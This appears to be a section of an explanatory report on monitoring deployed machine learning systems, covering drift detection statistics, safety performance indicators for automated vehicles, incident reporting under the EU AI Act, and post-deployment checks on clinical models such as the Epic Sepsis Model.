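By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no important change. The example below divides cases into bins by the model's risk score, and the error rate within each bin stays the same.

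| Bin | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI | Error rate in bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | 0.022 | 2% |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 | 5% |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.041 | 20% |

The PSI is about 0.063, so there is no alarm. But the overall error rate has risen from 6.5% to 8.3%, because more cases are now in the bin where the model does worst. If the low bin had the 20% error rate and the high bin the 2%, the PSI would be the same, but the overall error rate would have fallen from 11.9% to 10.1%. The PSI depends only on how the share of cases in each bin has changed, not on the model's error rate in each bin.

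The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test* compares one numerical feature at a time, without grouping its values into bins. For every value, it calculates the share of old cases and the share of new cases at or below that value, then takes the largest difference between the two shares. If 60% of last year's patients were 70 or younger and only 48% of this month's are, the difference at age 70 is 0.12. With a very large set of old cases, the 5% significance limit is about 1.36 ÷ √n, where n is the number of new cases. The limit is 0.136 for 100 new patients and 0.043 for 1,000, so if 0.12 is the largest difference, it is significant only in the larger group.

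Checking features separately can miss a change in how they combine. For example, a software bug could attach each patient's weight to someone else's record. The distributions of height and weight would not change, but many records would no longer make sense.

*Kernel two-sample tests* can compare many features together. They use a kernel, a function that scores how similar two records are. The best known, *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), works like this:

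1. Calculate the average similarity between pairs of old records, between pairs of new records, and between old and new records.
2. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third. The result is near zero if the groups have the same distribution.
3. Shuffle the records between the groups many times and recalculate. If few shuffles give a result as large as the real one, the difference is significant.

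All these comparisons need a window of recent data. Baier and Dragiev simulated one feature with windows of 10, 100 and 1,000 records. The smallest window showed large differences when nothing had changed, and the largest was slow to show a real change. They recommend the smallest window that doesn't show large differences on stable data.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

In the three-bin example, engineers can estimate accuracy by measuring the error rate in each bin on old labelled cases, then averaging those rates using the bins' current shares. *Importance weighting* extends this method to many features. Each old case gets a weight equal to how common such cases are now divided by how common they were before. In the example, the weights are 0.8, 1 and 1.5, and the estimated error rate is 8.3%. The method cannot estimate the error rate for kinds of case that were absent from the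 old data, because there are no old cases to reweight.

Other methods use the model's confidence. If a model assigns its answers to 100 cases an average probability of 90% of being right, and those probabilities are accurate, about ten answers will be wrong.

Importance weighting assumes that the relation between inputs and correct answers has not changed, and confidence methods assume that the model's probabilities are still accurate. Concept drift breaks both assumptions. If it raises the error rate in the high bin from 20% to 30%, the true overall error rate becomes 11.3%, but the importance-weighted estimate stays at 8.3%. A more sophisticated formula would not solve the problem, because any label-free method must give the same estimate for two hospitals with identical inputs and model outputs, even if the model is usually right at one and usually wrong at the other.

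Broken data can have the same effect. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a model that predicts which users will leave a music streaming service. In one scenario, users really became less active. In another, a simulated database fault recorded zero activity for half the users. Both changes make users look less active in the data, but only the first makes them more likely to leave.

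They compared importance weighting with *optimal transport*, which pairs each new record with an old one and copies the old label. This in effect assumes that the records have changed but the users' behaviour has not. The table gives the average error in each method's estimate of the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
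|---|---|---|---|
| User behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was true. When both changes happened together, assuming nothing had changed was more accurate than using either method. Leest and colleagues propose recording faults in the data pipeline, reproducing them on old labelled data, and also adjusting for changes in the population. This generally improved the estimates in their experiments, but engineers can only reproduce faults that their systems record.

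### Faults of drift alarms in practice

Testing many features produces many false alarms. If a monitor tests 14 independent features a day at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm each day is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives about 0.36% per feature. The monitor would still raise false alarms on about 18 days a year. Reducing that to about one day a year would require a level of about 0.02% per feature, and the monitor would miss more real changes.

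*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) reports a simulation of 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 features and no drift. With 50 records a day, a PSI alarm set at 0.2 went off on all 30 days. With 150 records a day it went off on about 12 days, and with 200 on fewer than two. Small samples inflate PSI. With ten bins and a large reference set, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly 9 ÷ n, where n is the number of records, which gives 0.18 for 50 records.

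Singh also added drift by shifting people's ages by up to 20 years. The KS test detected up to 90% of the days with drift, while MMD with default settings detected almost none. These results come from one dataset and one shifted feature, so they don't establish 200 records as a safe minimum elsewhere. Singh's conclusion that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduces false alarms is also doubtful, because the detailed results show the same counts with and without it.

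Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because even trivial changes become statistically significant. Suppose the three bins move from 50/30/20% to 49.8/30/20.2%. With a million new records, chance alone would produce a standard chi-squared result this extreme less than once in a million tests. Yet the overall error rate would rise by less than 0.04 percentage points. Engineers should therefore decide in advance how large a change matters, and make the alarm depend on the size of the change as well as its significance.

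Seasonal patterns also trigger alarms. For example, the number of payments in the past hour is lower at 4 a.m. than the all-day average. Baier and Dragiev compare live data from 2 p.m. with training data from the same time of day, which removes the daily pattern. Feng and colleagues suggest predicting the value for the season and monitoring the difference from it.

A monitor can also fail to raise an alert when it should. Baier and Dragiev point out that if a data table stops updating, some features may keep exactly the same distribution. A separate check on the age of the data would detect this fault.

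Finally, an average can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose the model's miss rate rises from 5% to 20% for a tenth of the positive cases and stays at 5% for the rest. The overall rate rises only to 6.5%. At two positive cases a day, detecting that increase would take nearly two years. Testing the affected group separately would require about 27 of its positive cases, which would take four and a half months to collect.

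*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) therefore applies CUSUM to a model's sensitivity, the share of cancers it finds, in under-represented or poorly served groups. But every extra group is another source of false alarms, so teams should choose the groups from their hazard analysis before looking at the results. If labels are available, *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) provides a way to test which groups have had a large decline in performance and whether changes in inputs or outcomes explain it.

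### Drift alarms compared with measured loss of accuracy

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested whether drift alarms correspond to harm in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. They took two public models that look for five conditions in chest X-rays and altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring them, changing their brightness or covering the centre. For each alteration, they used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare 200 normal images with 200 altered ones. A monitor that used a summary of the model's internal values raised an alarm in 97% of the tests, and one that used the model's output scores did so in 52%.

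They also changed the models' internal values in a way that mathematically could not affect the outputs. The internal monitor raised an alarm in all six of these tests, and the output monitor raised none.

The team then checked which signals could predict the loss of accuracy, measured mainly by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). The average change in the output probabilities predicted this loss best. Neither internal signal did better than guessing the average loss seen with other alterations. However, an internal signal best predicted how much worse the models became at ranking sick patients above healthy ones. A team monitoring a model therefore has to decide which kind of error matters before choosing what to monitor.

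The alterations were artificial, and both models had failed the study's minimum standard for accuracy on these images, so the 97% is not an estimate of how often alarms would occur in a hospital. But the test with unchanged outputs is convincing evidence that a drift alarm can be statistically correct and still irrelevant to patients.

Results from real hospital records are more mixed. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used data from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They trained a model to predict death in hospital within two weeks and ran MMD on its outputs to detect shifts without labels. They used the known outcomes to check the model's performance.

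Two of the hospitals had switched to a more sensitive troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, and the monitor found no shift. At another hospital, it detected changes in how often doctors ordered two other blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. Performance then fell in several patient groups, and the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who dies higher than one who survives, so a fall of that size is serious.

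The monitor found no shift when it compared the whole COVID-19 period with earlier data, but it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave, when it used a 14-day rolling window. The exact figures are uncertain because some patient groups were small and the largest falls were the most extreme results among many comparisons. Still, the study shows that drift alarms can accompany real harm, especially within particular groups.

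*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that three classifiers of satellite and aerial images lost accuracy on new datasets. Larger windows generally made the shifts easier to detect, but the improvement varied with the model, detector and dataset, so a window size that works for one model may not work for its replacement.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a method that tracks disagreement between models, instead of the distance between datasets, to avoid alarms on harmless shifts. The method's guarantee depends on assumptions about how the data have changed, so it cannot replace labels entirely.

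After a drift alarm, staff should first check for broken or missing data, which need a different fix from retraining the model. If the data are sound, the most sensible next step is usually for experts to label a random sample of recent cases, with extra cases from the group that changed most. Even 100 positive cases would probably reveal a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 15%, though not a rise to 8%. Teams should also label a smaller sample regularly when there is no alarm, because concept drift may not trigger one.

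## Measuring safety in the field and reporting incidents

A labelled sample can show that a model now misses 8% of cancers instead of 5%. Whether 8% is acceptable depends on what the safety case claims. Engineers connect field measurements to those claims with *safety performance indicators* (SPIs). *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and someone has to correct the system or the argument.

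Koopman and Kane call every other metric a *key performance indicator* (KPI). One example is how smoothly a self-driving car takes corners, which matters to passengers but may have little to do with crashes. Even a camera's rate of missed pedestrians is not an SPI until engineers work out what rate the car can tolerate, given its other sensors.

### From a claim to a response

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires SPIs. The weekly comparison with mapped signs in the stop-sign example could become one. All values here are invented for illustration:

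| Part | Stop-sign SPI |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector finds the sign by the time the car is 80 metres away, on at least 999 of every 1,000 approaches |
| Metric | Number of approaches each week on which it did not |
| Evidence | The cars' logs, compared with a map of stop signs |
| Threshold | 50 misses in 35,000 approaches |
| Response | Within one working day, the safety team lowers the speed limit for cars near the affected signs and starts looking for the cause |

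A fleet of 100 cars that each pass 50 stop signs a day makes 35,000 approaches a week. If the detector misses exactly 1 sign in 1,000, the fleet will average 35 misses a week. An alarm set at 36 misses would go off in nearly half of all weeks, even though the detector was meeting its claimed miss rate. Chance alone would produce 50 or more misses in only about one week in 100, and if the miss rate doubled, the fleet would almost certainly reach 50 in the first week.

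A single car could not run this check, because each car is expected to have only about one miss every three weeks. Koopman and Kane therefore distinguish SPIs from runtime monitors. Some SPI violations may also make a vehicle stop, but others can be seen only in the records of the whole fleet.

A safety performance indicator (SPI) can stay within its threshold even when the claim it monitors is false, as Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. For example, a metric that checks stop sign detections against a map would never count a missed temporary stop sign at roadworks, because the sign would not be on the map.

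*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Reed and colleagues, 2022) considers who should choose the threshold. TRL, a British transport research company, carried out the study for the UK government. A manufacturer can fit the threshold to its own vehicle and routes, but this makes companies hard to compare. A common threshold set by a regulator allows comparison but may suit some places badly. Perren and colleagues suggest starting with manufacturers' thresholds and moving towards common ones as data accumulate. The regulator would still have to see the evidence for each threshold and decide whether the public should accept the risk.

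### What a clean record proves

*Lagging indicators* count harm that has already happened. Perren and colleagues recommend three for automated vehicles: collisions grouped by severity, injuries to passengers, and other actual hazards such as fires. People care about these outcomes, but the worst are so rare that an unsafe fleet can go years without one.

Suppose each of n trials has the same small probability p of causing harm. The chance of no harm at all is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np). The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, so

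upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If an AI has read 3,000 scans without causing a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

For road deaths, n is the number of miles. Perren and colleagues quote a 2016 calculation by Kalra and Paddock that used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need more than 12 years. The US rate changes from year to year, and at 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles the required distance would be 250 million miles.

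After one year without a death, the upper limit on this fleet's death rate is about 13.7 per 100 million miles, more than 12 times the human rate. A fleet as safe as human drivers has a 79% chance of a year without deaths, and a fleet twice as dangerous still has a 62% chance.

Bad results can be convincing much sooner. At the human rate, the expected number of deaths in the fleet would be 0.24 a year, with about a 2.4% chance of two or more. Two deaths in the first year would therefore be good evidence that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. One death would be much weaker evidence, because the chance of at least one at the human rate is 21%. Perren and colleagues recommend recording crashes from the start partly because the records can reveal an unsafe vehicle quickly.

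The road death rate in British towns was 4.84 per billion miles. By one calculation, a hundred automated vehicles running there constantly at 20 mph would need almost 35 years without a death to show that they match this rate. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 1,132 years.

Software updates make the problem worse, because the calculation assumes a constant rate. If the US fleet gets new driving software every three months, each version covers about 5.5 million miles. Even if a version has no deaths, the upper limit on its death rate is about 50 times the human rate. Engineers can count earlier miles only if they can show that the update did not change the relevant behaviour.

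### Leading indicators and their link to harm

*Leading indicators* count events that may come before harm, such as near misses, hard braking, or pedestrians that one sensor failed to detect. These events are much more common than harm itself. If near misses happen once every 10,000 miles, the same 100 cars will record about 2,190 in a year, enough to estimate the rate to within about 4%. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone.

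Perren and colleagues recommend starting with four kinds of leading indicator, because the data are available and a link to safety seems likely:

- **Closeness to others**, such as *time to collision*, which is how long two road users have before they hit each other if neither changes speed or direction.
- **Disengagements**, when the vehicle leaves automated mode, and whether it then reached a minimal risk condition.
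- **Vehicle movement**, such as sharp acceleration or braking.
- **Traffic offences**, though the vehicle may not detect all of its own.

A count of these events does not measure how long they last. A car that comes too close to a cyclist once and a car that follows one too closely for ten minutes may each record one event. Perren and colleagues recommend calculating both the number of events and the share of driving time they take up.

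The main objection to these indicators is that nobody has shown how well they predict harm from automated vehicles. Hard braking is linked to crashes among human drivers, but an automated car might brake hard because it reacts quickly and correctly. There is also little comparable data on near misses by human drivers, so even a precise near-miss rate for automated cars may have no benchmark.

Perren and colleagues accept the objection but say companies should collect the data anyway and test the link as it accumulates. Each time a measure crosses its threshold, investigators would check what happened. In their example, 10% of the alarms for one measure come from collisions, 60% from clear near-collisions and 30% from nothing dangerous. They say this measure gives seven times as many useful events as collisions alone. For another measure, 10% of the alarms also come from collisions, but the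 other 90% are false, so it adds nothing to the collision data.

This is a sensible way to discard bad indicators, but the factor of seven is too generous. It assumes a near-collision is as informative as a collision, which is reasonable only if both have similar causes. For example, a car that brakes late for parked vans will have many near misses, while a car that cannot recognise a person lying in the road may have none before it kills someone.

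Companies also need to check for harm that their leading indicators failed to predict. Ratiu and colleagues propose *meta-SPIs*, which measure how well the other SPIs work. One flags any loss that occurs without an earlier SPI violation lower in the safety case. If 8 of a fleet's first 10 minor collisions had no such warning, the leading indicators need replacing, even if every alarm they raised was justified. Minor collisions are useful for this test because they are more common than deaths, though their causes may differ.

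Making an indicator a target can weaken its link to safety. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops raised this problem, known as Goodhart's law. For example, if a company rewards safety drivers for fewer disengagements, the drivers may wait longer before taking over.

### What to do after an incident

Suppose an automated car drives through a junction without stopping and a van hits it. The operator needs a procedure that staff have practised:

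1. **Detect the incident.** The car's sensors will probably register the impact. If the van had swerved and missed, the car might have recorded nothing unusual, because it never detected the sign. The operator therefore also needs reports from the police, insurers and the public.
2. **Preserve the records.** Staff copy the logs before newer data overwrite them, and keep the exact software that was running. An automatic update that night could destroy the best evidence.
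3. **Contain the risk.** Ratiu and colleagues list responses from lower speeds, through closing some areas to the cars, to grounding the whole fleet. If people are in immediate danger, this comes before copying the logs.
4. **Classify the incident.** Staff record how serious it was, search the fleet's logs for similar cases, and decide which reporting rules apply.
5. **Notify those who need to know.** These include the authorities, anyone harmed, and other operators using the same model. A first report can say that the cause is unknown.
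6. **Find the cause.** Engineers replay the recorded images through the same software, then change one thing at a time, such as the lighting or the detector version.
7. **Revise the hazard analysis.** Engineers add the missing hazard or assumption, correct the safety case, and ask why no leading indicator gave a warning.

Ratiu and colleagues want a root-cause analysis for every SPI violation, even when nobody was harmed. They accept that engineers may not find the cause in time, and that restricting the fleet may not be enough. Any restriction on the fleet should therefore stay in place until there is evidence that the fix works, even if the investigation has a deadline.

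How long an operator can investigate a fault before restricting its cars depends on the size of the fleet. If a fault causes one extra collision per million miles and the investigation takes ten days, a fleet of 100 cars driving a total of 60,000 miles a day would be expected to have 0.6 extra collisions in that time. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving the same distance, would be expected to have 60. The operator of the larger fleet can't wait for the investigation to finish before restricting the cars, even though the risk on any one journey is the same.

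### What the log must hold

Investigators can replay the junction only if the log contains enough to reconstruct what happened. For most systems, that means:

- the input, or enough of it to run the model again, with times from a common clock
- the versions of the model, its thresholds, the sensors and their software
- the output, the monitors' scores, and any fallback that started
- what the system showed to people, and what they did next
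- the number of miles driven or cases processed, including those without a problem

Teams can easily forget the last item. A log that records only alarms might contain 20 near misses in March and 40 in April, but without the mileage nobody can tell whether driving became more dangerous. Such a log also omits cases where the monitor should have raised an alarm but did not. Logging a random sample of ordinary cases helps with both problems.

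According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 requires engineers to link safety performance indicator (SPI) data to the configuration that produced them. In Scotland, the image headers happened to include the X-ray software version, which provided this link.

Severe crashes can destroy the recorder or the sensor that should trigger it. Perren and colleagues warn that this could make a fleet's crashes look milder than they were. Sending a short record off the vehicle immediately reduces the loss, if the network is working. When a system runs on many computers, each may keep only part of the log. A shared case number lets investigators put the parts together.

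### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act legally requires part of this for *high-risk* systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as some kinds of biometrics, and AI in some products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The EU amended the Act in July 2026.

Article 72 of the AI Act (official text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* page) requires the provider to have a post-market monitoring system in proportion to the risk. The provider must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime and use them to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the monitoring also covers how the system interacts with other AI systems. The data may come from deployers or other sources. The technical documentation includes a written monitoring plan, and providers that already have a plan under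 certain EU product laws can add the missing elements to it.

The European Commission was due to issue a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The amended article instead requires guidance that includes a template by 2 September 2027. According to the amending regulation, the template is voluntary, and the change lets providers fit the plan to their own organisation. Two providers of similar systems may therefore measure quite different things.

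The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the provider and deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. That minimum is far too short for breast screening, where Kelly and colleagues needed 39 months to identify the missed cancers. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If a system seems to present a risk, the deployer must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. The deployer must also tell them immediately about any serious incident.

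Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where they happened. In the 2024 text, the report is due as soon as the provider establishes that the system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. There are also final deadlines, which run from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Final deadline |
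|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law affecting people in several countries | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. A provider that wants to install a fix on the first day should therefore report that day. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning as one purpose of these reports, since authorities may see a pattern across incidents that look isolated to each provider.

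It is unclear when these duties begin. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and an unofficial copy, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, gives that date for incident reports. The July amendment did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, but it did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and the duties on logs and deployers. These now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

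Formally, providers of high-risk systems already have to monitor them and report incidents, but the rules that make a system high-risk do not yet apply. Under the amended Article 111, if a system is on the market before the postponed rules apply, the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Most providers will therefore probably not have to file their first Article 73 report until December 2027 or later, though the amendment's explanation of the dates does not settle this. A provider that has to set up monitoring anyway has little to gain from waiting until then.

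Civil aviation and, since July, machinery fall mainly under their own laws, so Articles 72 and 73 of the Act do not apply to them directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements for AI in machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028. Medicine, vehicles and general-purpose AI models also have their own reporting rules.

### Why companies share so little incident data

A report to a regulator doesn't automatically help another hospital or car company avoid the same failure. Participants in NIST's workshops wanted to learn from one another's incidents but described several obstacles. Rao and colleagues also found that the term "AI incident" has no settled meaning, that each public database uses its own criteria, and that there is no central body to report to. One participant did not know where to report bad model behaviour rather than an ordinary security flaw. Others complained that incident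 monitoring depends too much on news coverage.

The workshop comments and the research that Rao and colleagues reviewed describe obstacles for both providers and deployers, though the comments are anonymous and so cannot show which obstacle each group considers the main one. A provider often does not know how customers use its model unless they monitor that use and report it. It may also withhold information to protect trade secrets or avoid lawsuits, and its privacy commitments to business customers can prevent it from sharing logs. A deployer often cannot see inside the provider's product or find out what the provider does with its data. It may also lack the expertise to recognise that an AI fault caused a problem, and it may not want to pay for monitoring.

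Some harms are also spread too thinly for anyone to report. If a model gives thousands of people slightly worse advice, each case may look trivial or go unnoticed, so incident reports cannot replace regular measurement of outcomes across all users.

The AI Act defines serious incidents and requires providers in the EU to report them to an authority, but this duty doesn't cover near misses or most SPI violations. Deployers can close part of this gap when they buy a system. A hospital's contract could require the vendor to warn it within two days if another customer reports a similar fault. In return, the hospital could send the vendor monthly recall rates and software versions, which contain no patient records.

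## Monitoring clinical models

Drift charts and incident reports are useful for any model, but hospitals need further checks because the same model can perform very differently in two hospitals and because staff decide what happens after each output. Each hospital has to test the model on its own patients and break down the results by patient group and by scanner or laboratory. It also has to count the alerts, find out which ones staff dismiss, and measure delays as well as wrong answers. Treatment complicates these checks because it can prevent the event that the model predicted.

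### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test. NHLBI, a US government research institute, summarises the results. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, and 2,552 of the stays (7%) involved sepsis. The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%), yet it sent alerts for 18% of all stays. These figures imply that only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis.

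Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* adds that the model caught sepsis that clinicians had missed in only 7% of all patients with sepsis. This is probably the most important number for a hospital, because an alert about a patient already on antibiotics changes little. Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's. Epic based its definition on treatment, while the researchers used criteria from US health agencies.

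Michigan had already paused the alerts in April 2020, when COVID-19 changed its mix of patients. The rise in alerts helps explain why. Across the 24 hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied, the number of patients fell by 35% between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. A hospital can justify a pause on workload alone, since even accurate alerts are useless if nobody has time to respond. But a pause also stops correct alerts, and the study did not measure whether this delayed any patient's treatment.

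Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. For each health system, they found the score threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

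| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerted patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the original at every site, but the thresholds differ so much that no hospital could safely copy another's. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee useful alerts. MetroHealth has the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerted patients had sepsis than in Oregon, because sepsis is rarer at MetroHealth.

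In the first hour, the model gives no reliable score until a blood count is available, so the test excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases rather than 60%. A hospital could raise the 42% figure by doing blood counts faster, without changing the model.

According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original. Wong and colleagues collected their data right after each site introduced the new version, so their results are a good baseline for monitoring but cannot show how its performance will change over time. They also did not test whether the model saves lives.

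### Checks at each hospital

*RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar local test for radiology. The hospital collects images that cover its own patient groups, scanner models and diseases, runs the AI on them and chooses a threshold. Once the AI is in use, software checks that each image is of the right type, shows the right body part and is clear enough, and that the scanner settings are within the specified limits. In Scotland, a check on the X-ray machine's software version would also have belonged on this list.

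Measuring a model's performance by patient group requires enough cases in each group. Wong and colleagues compared the sepsis model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences except those associated with how common sepsis was in each group. But MetroHealth had only 30 Asian patients with sepsis. If the model caught 60% of them, the true figure could be anywhere from about 42% to 78%. Small groups therefore require pooling results from several years or hospitals.

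The measured alert load depends on what the hospital counts. The Epic model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. At Emory, a quarter of alerted patients had sepsis at some point in their stay, but only about one high score in 24 came in the four hours before sepsis began. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces interruptions but doesn't make the alerts more accurate. A hospital can also have a nurse screen alerts before they reach a doctor, but *From model failure to system harm* warns that this may only move the work elsewhere, so the count should include the work of everyone who handles an alert.

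Staff accept fewer alerts as they see more of them, according to *From model failure to system harm*. A rising override rate could mean that the model has worsened or that staff have tired of it. To tell the difference, doctors can review a random sample of dismissed alerts and check how many patients needed treatment.

AI outputs that clinicians accept also need checking. Marcus Schabacker, head of the US patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, gives the example of a hospital that requires a clinician to look at every X-ray an AI has read. He questions how much protection this provides, since a brief glance may miss a serious error (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). The hospital can measure this by having a second expert re-read a sample of the images and counting how many of the AI's errors the first clinician corrected.

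Even a correct alert can come too late. At Emory, correct alerts came a median of 1.4 hours before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering antibiotics, compared with 7.1 hours at Michigan. If staff at Emory took an hour to respond, they would lose most of that lead. Monitoring should therefore cover the whole time from the abnormal blood result to treatment, including the time the software takes.

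### When treatment makes a correct alert look wrong

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will be back in hospital within 30 days of going home. For patients at high risk, a doctor can schedule a follow-up appointment on the fifth day. Suppose that the model flags 200 of 1,000 patients and that follow-up prevents half of their readmissions. These numbers are invented:

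| | Nobody acts on the flags | Every flagged patient gets follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients readmitted | 80 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Other patients readmitted | 40 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Share of flags that were right | 40% | 20% |
| Share of readmissions the model flagged | 67% | 50% |
| Total readmissions | 120 | 80 |

The model and the patients are the same in both columns. Follow-up has prevented 40 readmissions, and each one now counts as a false alarm. If the hospital retrained the model on these records, the new version would rate such patients as fairly low risk and might stop flagging them, so they would lose the follow-up that had kept them out of hospital.

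The hospital cannot tell what happened from the readmission figures alone, because it would record the same numbers as in the right-hand column if follow-up had no effect and the flagged patients' true risk had fallen to 20%.

Sepsis alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues counted patients as septic only if a doctor had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both for a patient who doesn't have sepsis, and the false alert could then count as correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was limited, because recorded sepsis rates changed little when the new model was introduced and all four sites had already been using the old one.

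Several partial remedies exist:

- **Measure accuracy in shadow mode before anyone acts on the output.** This gives a clean baseline, but it goes out of date. It is also hard to repeat later. The four health systems could not silence their sepsis alerts for a test because they relied on them for patient care.
- **Use flagged patients who did not get the treatment.** If doctors arranged follow-up for a random half of the flagged patients, about 40 of the other 100 should return. In practice doctors choose the patients they worry about most, so the rest are healthier. Statisticians can give more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones, but this fails if doctors acted on something that is not in the records. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, apply causal inference, the family of methods that includes such weighting.
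- **Withhold a small random share of alerts.** This is the most reliable comparison, but it is ethical only if there is real doubt about whether the alerts help.
- **Track outcomes for all patients.** In the example, total readmissions fall from 120 to 80, which suggests that the model and the follow-up work well together. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) argues that the usual accuracy measures cannot show this benefit. However, total readmissions could also fall for unrelated reasons, so the hospital needs a comparison, such as wards that start using the model later.

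Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, adapted the CUSUM chart to this problem, with alarm limits that change over time. They tried it on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using data from the COVID-19 pandemic. Their simulations also examined how too much trust in a model can delay the detection of a decline. In the example above, 100 in every 1,000 discharges remain untreated if doctors follow up half of the flagged patients, but only ten if they follow up 95%, so collecting the same number of untreated cases takes ten times as long.

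Hospitals should at least record which treatments followed each alert, and when. Without those records, none of the statistical corrections is possible.

### How much monitoring takes place

The US Veterans Health Administration has used one risk model nationally for years, so its drift is unusually easy to study. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found relatively little drift between 2016 and 2019, and treated the pandemic years as a separate period of sudden drift. It warns that models may decline faster in hospitals with more varied patients or quickly changing care, and recommends regular audits with recertification, as well as real-time warnings to staff when a decline could harm patients.

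Such audits seem to be rare. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites an analysis by Dolin and colleagues in which only about 9% of the healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had plans for surveillance after release. Some companies may monitor their products without a formal plan, so the share of models that are monitored could be higher. *From Algorithm to Bedside* says that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated.

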